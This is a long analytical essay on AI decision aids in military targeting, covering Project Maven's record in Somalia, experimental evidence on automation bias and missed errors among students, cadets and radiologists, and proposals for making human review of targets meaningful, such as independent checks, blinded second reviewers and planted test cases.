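The American campaign in Somalia, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab, was more than a decade old when Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase. The early software detected objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The figures below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept version. The last row is calculated from the first two.

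| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large perhaps one time in four or five.

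Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim, but doesn't conclude that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. For the same reason, the data couldn't have revealed any modest benefit.

Maven's role is clearer in one case from Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later said he had been driving home with two friends when helicopters fired on them. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi has matched the right vehicle, the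 software corrected a human omission, but detecting the vehicle didn't show who was inside.

### What else changed in 2017?

Early in 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) also describes these changes. Looser rules could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The US military also made more use of private contractors.

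The timing favours this explanation. By its own count, the US military carried out 35 strikes from April to December 2017 and 47 in 2018, when Maven was in place, or about four a month in both periods. The pace of acknowledged strikes had therefore risen before Maven arrived, and it then stayed level for a year. It rose again in early 2019, when the military acknowledged 28 strikes by the beginning of April. Maven may have contributed to that second rise, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. Shabibi's comparison is also harder to interpret because its "before" period includes about eight months under the looser rules.

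Early Maven may not have been accurate enough to help much. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in a book on the project that the first models correctly detected under 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times under 10%. But they may have done better in Somalia, because the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of Somali footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

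The death counts are uncertain. Several forces carry out strikes in Somalia, and counts that use broad criteria can attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, according to an analysis on Hiiraan Online. The US military's figures probably understate the deaths by much more than such criteria overstate them. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign, while the US military has confirmed five. In 2018 US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties and judged two credible, according to The Intercept (2019). The Intercept found no sign in the command's document that anyone had interviewed witnesses or relatives.

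Asked about the 2026 analysis, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them. In the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes, the spokesperson did not address the Somali figures. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

### What would outsiders need to see?

Airwars can count strikes and deaths but not the targets that reviewers rejected. To judge a review, outsiders would first need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, not just the average. If reviewers cleared 900 names in 20 seconds each and studied another 100 for 47 minutes each, the average would be five minutes per name.

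A rejection rate means little without an error rate. If one proposed target in ten is wrong and reviewers reject one in 100, they have caught at most a tenth of the mistakes. If only one in 200 is wrong, the same rejection rate could mean they are rejecting good targets. The reasons for rejection matter too. A reviewer who drops a target because the man has left the house or no suitable bomb is available hasn't tested whether the man is a fighter.

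Investigators would also need to know what data the reviewer saw. A reviewer who saw only a score of 83 and a voice recording could check much less than one who saw the original intercepts, their dates and a note that the phone had changed hands the month before. Unless the system saved what was on the screen during the review, the reviewer's memory may be the only evidence.

Armed forces have good reason to keep some of this secret, because militants who knew the features and thresholds could learn to avoid them. Publishing the number of targets proposed and rejected, with the range of review times, would reveal much less, and inspectors with security clearance could examine the rest. No such figures are public for Gaza or Somalia. The United States carried out 144 strikes in Somalia in the first year of Trump's second term, and Oladipo reports that Africa Command has also stopped giving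 reporters casualty estimates while it finalises a new policy.

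## How often do people catch an aid's errors and omissions?

Outsiders don't know how often reviewers in Gaza or Somalia stopped a wrong target, so the best evidence on human checking comes from experiments, mostly with students, cadets and doctors. The results vary a lot, but people using an aid are usually less likely to find something it missed than people working without one.

### Too much trust and too little

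A reviewer makes a commission error by acting on the aid's wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on one of the flour lorries it marked outside the port. The reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a missile lorry in the drone video because the aid drew no box around it. Psychologists treat both as automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject correct advice because it came from a machine.

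Experiments on omission errors test a fairly easy case, because the item the aid fails to flag is still somewhere on the screen, unlike the bakery's delivery records or the alternatives lost in Talbert's triage trap. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the Minab entry was sound.

Writers on military AI often illustrate the two tendencies with two air-defence disasters. In the 2003 Patriot case that Talbert cites, the system labelled a British Tornado an anti-radar missile and an American F/A-18 a ballistic missile, and the batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures, including a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Misplaced trust explains only part of the case. The British inquiry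 into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace and had less to check the label against than Talbert's account implies.

The other disaster happened in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. According to the US Navy's inquiry, however, the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. It looks more like the crew misread its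 instruments than overruled a correct identification.

### The West Point experiment

Horowitz and Kahn ran the original version of the experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then saw advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

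After AI advice, the people who knew least about AI switched their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some knowledge and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong and counted switches the same either way, so a high switching rate doesn't show that people relied on the AI too much. Respondents also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, and any who were guessing had little to lose by taking advice.

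In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Everyone learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. Participants read on the screen that the adviser was either extensively tested or still in training.

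The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

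The adjusted figures are about twice as high because they leave out the rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. They better reflect how people handle a wrong recommendation. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and civilians nearly one time in five.

Kahn and colleagues find no real difference between the groups, but the 45% they count as algorithm aversion is a poor measure of how often people reject good advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in four-ninths of them, which should give about 524 AI-advised rounds. The researchers analysed 516, so they can't have removed the many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right the first time and kept that answer therefore counts as averse.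 Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, and half the advice was correct, such cases would make up about 39 of the 44 percentage points. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets' lower rate of wrong switches is more convincing, but the reason is unclear. They knew more about AI than the civilians and were less likely to think it more accurate than people. They also responded to how well tested the adviser was, switching 8.5% of the time when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training, while the civilians treated both alike. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help. However, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian. Something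 else about West Point, or about the people who go there, could explain the gap.

Cadets are also not commanders, and these cadets volunteered for a survey of about 12 minutes for a tiny amount of course credit. Of those invited, 55% did not complete it. The civilians had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task hasn't changed, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice may have changed. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want others to test sergeants and mid-career officers. No such experiment with serving officers seems to have appeared yet.

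Another difference from targeting is that respondents gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. People who have already formed a view probably find it easier to resist a wrong suggestion.

The experiment could not measure omission errors, which is a more important limitation for a commander who wants to know what an aid left out. Every round showed one aircraft and asked one question about it, so nobody had to notice a second aircraft that the AI had failed to mention. People who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

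### Eighty students and an imperfect monitor

Psychologists had measured omission errors by 2000, when Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* reported on an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same study.

The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events. The researchers had warned the students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

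Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups had everything they needed on the screen, but those with the monitor apparently looked less often. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underrated the monitor, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. So they probably relied on it for some reason other than blind faith, perhaps because the joystick took most of their attention. The monitor still helped them overall. They responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the students without one.

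In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of events they missed. A warning to be sceptical is less useful for catching missed events because no instruction appears to prompt a check, so people would have to keep checking every gauge.

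### The cancers that AI missed

Results from students in a 1990s simulator are weak evidence of how trained analysts would perform. Results from radiologists are better evidence, because radiologists search images for a living and later tests can establish what was there.

In July 2026, Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published a study of ten mammogram readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, eye-tracking cameras showed that readers using the tool looked at these cases less often and for less time.

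In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) invented the AI results so that they could choose which cancers the "AI" missed. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once unaided and three times with the fake results. For four patients with lung cancer, the fake result was "Normal". The radiologists found these cancers in nearly all of their unaided readings, so the additional misses with the fake results can't be due to the AI missing the hardest cases. But each session included only 20 readings of these cancers, so the exact miss rates are uncertain. The paper also cites an older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which compared separate groups of readers with and without detection software.

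The table shows how often people found the things that the aid had missed.

| Task | Found without an aid | Found with an aid that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, 80 students | 97% | 59% |
| Mammograms, older software (Alberdi) | 46% | 21% |
| Chest X-rays, fake AI (Bernstein) | 97% | 67% to 79% |
| Mammograms, commercial AI (Taib) | 71% | 39% |

The tasks differ too much for a meaningful average, but the drop is large in every row. However, it applies only to cases in which the aid failed. A week after Taib's study, the same journal published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

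Both effects appear in one study of capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera that films the small intestine. Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, had two specialists read each of 249 videos, one with AI boxes drawn on the video and the other without. With AI, the share of lesions found rose from 86.4% to 98.8%, and the average reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. The readers with AI went through the whole video and were free to record anything they saw, but they recorded no lesions that the software had not boxed. Readers without AI found 18 lesions that the aided readers missed.

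The software missed so little partly because the researchers had set its threshold very low. It drew about 1,470 boxes per video, and 63% of them contained no lesion. The specialists were good at dismissing false boxes but found no lesions that the software had missed. Armed forces could hardly use such a low threshold to find targets, because each false box might be a family's car. A low threshold might make more sense for finding civilians near a target, where a false alarm only takes time to check.

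Even the 98.8% is probably too high. The researchers counted a lesion only if at least one of the two readers had recorded it, so lesions that both missed don't appear in the total. A military test would have the same problem if its answer key came from analysts who had used the aid.

### Are people less vigilant when the aid is better?

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes the bias more likely. But the comparison is between consistent and varying accuracy, so people may be responding to the aid's predictability as well as its accuracy.

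In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when an aid with a good record makes mistakes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions added to their trust in the aid.

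When a better aid makes analysts less vigilant, the total number of mistakes can still fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old aid misses 100 launchers out of 1,000 and the analysts find half of those, so 50 go undetected. A new aid misses only 20, but the analysts now trust it and find just two, so 18 go undetected. The total is lower even though the analysts catch a tenth of the aid's misses instead of half. If the new aid had missed 60 and the analysts had found six, 54 would have gone undetected, more than with the old, less accurate aid. A commander can't tell which case applies without measuring how the analysts and the aid perform together.

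### When people do catch the machine

Experience helps people catch an aid's errors in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked at brain scans, some of which carried false AI alarms. Without AI, inexperienced doctors rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false alarms, they did so in only seven. Very experienced doctors did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. These errors were all false alarms, though, and rejecting a false alarm is a different skill from finding something the AI has missed.

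Some radiologists find what the AI missed. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of patients with brittle bones, lists 86 instances in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of these, including 52 in which the AI had missed a finding. This is encouraging, but the list leaves out every miss that most of the radiologists accepted, so it can't show what share of the AI's misses they caught.

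People can also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. In many breast-screening programmes, a second reader checks the first reader's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of the second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI gave more false alarms. Automation bias is therefore common, but planners cannot assume the same rate for every group of reviewers.

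### Omissions in written summaries

Omissions are harder to catch in a written summary than in a radiology scan, because the radiologist can look at the whole image, while a fact that the software left out of a summary may not appear anywhere in what the reader sees. This matters more for targeting now that language models summarise documents for the staff.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it properly.

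*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, collects the few published figures on omissions in text. In Biro's work, doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of factual errors, so people don't always do worse with missing facts than with wrong ones. In another study, clinicians who had the source document next to the text found 50.4% of the omissions. Twelve radiologists found 62% of missing words on average, but a missing word often leaves a sentence that visibly doesn't make sense.

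A second AI is not yet an obvious substitute for these readers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the best language-model setups caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions, though on different material. If clinicians miss half of a text's omissions with the original document in front of them, an analyst who approves a summary without opening the target file will probably miss more.

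## What makes a human review meaningful rather than nominal?

A review is meaningful if the reviewer can detect and stop a wrong recommendation; otherwise it is nominal. The doctors and students who overlooked what an aid had missed were mostly doing their best, so telling military reviewers to be careful probably won't help much. They also need a way to find mistakes.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for anyone overseeing a high-risk AI system. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when to use that power, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. Someone who approves strikes needs to meet all four, as well as requirements more specific to that task.

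| The reviewer needs | What goes wrong without it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the aid has not used | The reviewer repeats the aid's mistake | The share of reviews in which someone consulted another source |
| Knowledge of the aid's sources and gaps | A missing record looks like a clean one | Reviewers write down what the aid can't see, and engineers mark the answers |
| Time | The reviewer can only confirm what is on the screen | The full range of review times, and the errors caught at each length |
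| Competence | The reviewer sees the evidence and misreads it | Tests on old cases that investigators have resolved |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | The reviewer doubts the target but approves it | Refusals, how many a superior reversed, and how the refusers' careers went |
| A record that others can audit | Nobody can tell a good review from a bad one | Whether an outsider can reconstruct a random sample of decisions |

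A meaningful review has several requirements, and exceeding one doesn't make up for missing another. For example, a reviewer with an hour to spare but no second source has nothing to check a wrong entry against.

### What each condition adds

*Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2025) reports that the US military has admitted that inaccurate or incomplete information led to several operations that may have killed civilians. A commander can't find a missing fact by rereading an incomplete file. The Israeli procedure that JUSTICE describes goes further by requiring the commander to start from the underlying sensor data, the timestamps on the images and the intercepts. The timestamps could show that an image is old, but if the AI aid used the same images and intercepts, the commander still has no second source.

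Reviewers also need to know where the aid is weak, because they can hardly correct for a weakness they don't know about. In Catalonia, prison officials use an algorithm called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which the officials disagreed with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended, and the system doesn't show officials that figure. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials trust the algorithm blindly, since it covers every rating and many of the low-risk ones may be right.

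Even a general warning can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias, although the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. A warning to a targeting reviewer could be more precise, such as a note that the property records stop in 2021.

More time helps only if the reviewer has a way to use it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people had to wait before answering and still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Competence is easier to arrange, because a force can test people before they start. The Georgetown think tank CSET recommends that everyone who uses a decision aid in lethal operations pass an exam suited to their role.

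A reviewer's authority can exist only on paper. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that seem to let a person intervene but make no difference, such as a broken stop button or an office that ignores objections by default. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The finding doesn't show how well anyone checked, but a reviewer who feels this way may see little point in looking for more evidence. Small details of the software also matter. Talbert points out that people will tend to approve a target if approving it takes one click and questioning it takes five.

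The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends a military counterpart to an aircraft's black box. This record would cover malfunctions and other events during use, or how the people involved saw them, and need not include the technical data. The project drew its advice from 49 specialists and did not test it in experiments.

### Wolf's two kinds of check

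Wolf distinguishes two ways a person can notice that the aid has wrongly listed a civilian. One is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the data behind it and judges whether it looks right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace the aid's whole calculation in the time available, so this test depends on judgement or even gut feeling. The reviewer might notice that a photograph is four years old, or that two reports about the same phone contradict each other.

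The other way is to check the target against a feature the aid has not used. The reported check in Gaza that a target was male is one example, and asking the town hall who rents the warehouse is another. Such a check can reveal a mistake even when the aid's data look consistent. But the person making the check can also get it wrong, and every added check will reject some real targets.

How useful a check is depends on how much more often fighters pass it than civilians do. On the invented list of 16,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, 62% of the people are fighters. Suppose reviewers obtain independent evidence on each name, and 90% of the fighters but only 10% of the civilians pass and stay on the list. Fighters then make up about 94% of it. Checking only that each person is male helps much less. If all the fighters and 95% of the civilians are men, the share of fighters rises to about 63%.

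| Check | Fighters left | Civilians left | Share who are fighters | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% | None |
| Male only, 20 seconds each | 16,000 | 9,310 | 63% | 143 hours |
| Independent evidence, 20 minutes each | 14,400 | 980 | 94% | 8,600 hours |

Fifty reviewers could finish the male-only check in under three hours. The independent check would take them 21 or 22 eight-hour working days. The short check does some good, removing 490 civilians and no fighters, but it leaves 9,310 civilians on the list. The danger is that headquarters records both checks as "human review".

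The 10% is also harder to achieve than it looks. The civilians on this list are there because their phones, addresses and contacts resemble those of fighters, so a plausibility test based on the same phones and addresses will pass most of them. If 90% of the fighters and 90% of the civilians passed, the list would get shorter but the probability would still be 62%, however long the reviewers took.

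Further checks bring smaller returns. The first check removed 8,820 civilians from the target list, at about one hour each. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would take another 5,127 hours and remove 882 more, at nearly six hours each. Under Wolf's test of feasibility, the law may therefore require the first check but not the second.

### Why no check of the list finds what never entered it

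The independent check can reveal a missing fact about someone on the list, because the reviewer looks outside the aid's data. But the 4,000 fighters the aid never flagged have no file for a reviewer to open, so the check can't find them. For the same reason, it can't find launchers the aid missed or courses of action the aid ranked too low to show. The check also wrongly clears 1,600 fighters who were on the list, so 5,600 of the 20,000 are now off it.

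To find targets that the aid missed, somebody has to search without starting from its results. A headquarters could give analysts a small area to search before they see what the aid found there. Suppose the aid marks 80 launchers and the analysts find 50, including 40 that the aid also marked. The aid has found 80% of the analysts' launchers, so its 80 are probably about 80% of the total. That suggests about 100 launchers in all, of which the aid missed about 20, including ten that the analysts found.

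Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if some launchers are so well hidden that both searches miss them, and it doesn't show where the other ten are. But it gives the commander a figure for what the aid leaves out, which can't be worked out from the list alone.

### Showing alternatives and searching for protected sites

No single measure satisfies all six conditions. A NATO research group identified 17 methods for keeping AI systems under human control and concluded that there is no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*.

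An aid that has to show rival explanations also needs a way to choose them. Sterz and colleagues describe a promising method called conformal prediction. The software gives a set of possible answers, selected so that the set includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A set containing only "missile launcher" indicates fairly high confidence. If the set also contains "delivery lorry", a person has to decide. In certain tasks, people who chose from such a set did better overall.

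The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones engineers used to calibrate the software, and an enemy will try to prevent that resemblance. The set also can't include an explanation for which the software has no category. Longer sets take longer to read, so reviewers in a hurry may pick the first answer.

The aid could also show its evidence. The AutoPractices Project suggests displaying the data points used to identify a target. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced excessive reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A link that opens the drone footage at the right second would meet that condition, but a list of 40 weighted features probably wouldn't.

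A list of the sources that the aid has not searched is easy to produce. The reviewer would see from it that the aid has no property records after 2021 and no delivery records. But if the same list appears on every file, reviewers will stop reading it. The aid could instead show only the gaps that are relevant to the target, such as missing tenancy records when the target is a building.

Software can also search for protected sites automatically. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, a Palantir engineer describes the company's tool, the Collateral Concern Check Framework. It searches the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The customer sets the search distance, the number of checks and the data to search, although the no-strike list is always included. Palantir also sees potential in adding phone locations,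 social media and material from aid organisations, because the no-strike list can be out of date. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and the article gives no figures for how many sites the tool finds or misses.

The idea is sound, because the search is automatic and can use data that played no part in choosing the target. It is also easy to run, although someone has to look at every hit. Widening the search radius from 100 metres to 500 covers 25 times the area and, in an evenly built-up town, would return roughly 25 times as many schools and clinics. A customer under pressure may therefore choose a small radius and few data sources, and the screen will still show that the check found nothing.

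Another vendor document, Palantir's *Target Workbench*, advertises alerts about the "decay time of intelligence", or how soon it goes out of date. Commanders reportedly approved the school in Minab as a target despite a warning about old data, so such an alert is of little use unless somebody has to resolve it before the strike.

### Separating people and hiding scores

Talbert wants the people who authorise a strike to be different from those who find the target, where there are enough staff. American dynamic targeting mostly works this way already. Small units could use a short break or a second look instead. These measures take manpower and time, which Talbert accepts.

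A second person adds most when they are independent of the first. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that two inspectors who each find 70% of the faults will together find 91% if their misses are unrelated.

The second inspector often relies on the first. Cymek had people search for rare targets in images designed to resemble a mammography task. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching, while those who couldn't see them showed no sign of reduced effort. Under both arrangements, pairs still found more targets than people working alone. The approver should therefore look at the images before seeing what the finder marked. But if both people start from the aid's list, they will both miss whatever it left out.

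Talbert also proposes that the aid show its recommendation but hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, so that the analyst doesn't simply defer to a figure like 95%. Experiments have mostly tested a stronger version, in which people judge before they see any recommendation.

Agudo and colleagues gave 150 people three criminal cases to judge from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI that was wrong in the last case. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first. But the benefit of judging first largely disappeared once that group saw the wrong advice too. When people had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

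A first judgement is therefore most useful if the reviewer can't quietly abandon it. The software could keep the reviewer's first and final answers and send the file to another officer whenever they differ. Counting these files would also show how often the aid changes reviewers' minds.

Hiding the score permanently could do harm. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people performed better when they could see the AI's confidence, though some weren't sure whether to trust the number. That finding is compatible with Talbert's proposal, which only delays the score.

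Psychologists call measures that make people stop and think "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people and found that they reduced excessive reliance on AI more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that participants in this experiment also relied less on the AI when it was right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that the measures that worked best often annoyed the people who had to use them. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three cognitive forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's influence.

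### Written reasons, opposing teams and planted errors

Talbert would have the decision-maker write one sentence, before authorising a strike, on why the target meets the criteria now. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 targets would take a little over eight hours of staff time. The obvious risk is that people will paste a stock phrase into every file, and Talbert warns that such rules can become a ritual. To guard against this, headquarters could require each reason to cite at least one piece of evidence other than the aid's score. Auditors could then count identical sentences and check whether the evidence exists. Talbert offers no experiment on written reasons, and forcing measures failed in the psychiatric study, which is a reason not to expect too much.

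An opposing team tries to prove that the target is something else, or to hide a real target from the aid. Talbert's hotel exercise shows the value of this, since a man with a simple disguise exposed a gap that no malfunction report would have revealed. Most of the evidence for such teams in targeting is similarly anecdotal. They also take a lot of time. Four people spending two hours on each of 1,000 targets would need 8,000 person-hours, so a force could use such teams only on a sample of targets, or on the aid's features and thresholds. The teams will fail if they see only the data that the aid used, or if commanders ignore them so often that they stop trying.

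There is better evidence for planting errors. At airports, software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of some passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that regulators in many countries require this, and that airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too much. The paper also warns that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

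Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added known targets and told the students afterwards what they had found or missed, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting mainly helped people find the kind that was planted more often. Planting more missile launchers would therefore do little to help reviewers notice civilian sites such as bakeries.

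A targeting staff could test reviewers by planting old cases that investigators have since resolved, such as a supposed depot that turned out to be a school. To test for omissions, engineers could remove the box that marks a known launcher and see whether anyone finds it. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 36% and 64%. That range is wide, but outsiders know far less about any review in Gaza, Somalia or Iran.

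Planted files add considerable work. Becker and colleagues added 50 trials to 250, so one trial in six was an exercise. The worst possible failure is that a planted target leads to a real strike, so the software must block any planted file before it reaches the people who assign weapons. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted files and review only those carefully.

### When delay costs lives

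All of these measures take time, and retired US Air Force general David Deptula argues that waiting also kills people. Deptula led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, when the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because for some targets the rules required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

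The objection is serious, and a commander who counts only the deaths from wrong strikes will review too much. But Deptula's examples are about how senior the approver had to be and how much certainty the rules required. Deptula blames the delays in Afghanistan on policy restrictions, not a shortage of intelligence or technology. A 20-minute check by someone with access to the right evidence is a very small part of 45 days, and software that finds the evidence faster could shorten the rest.

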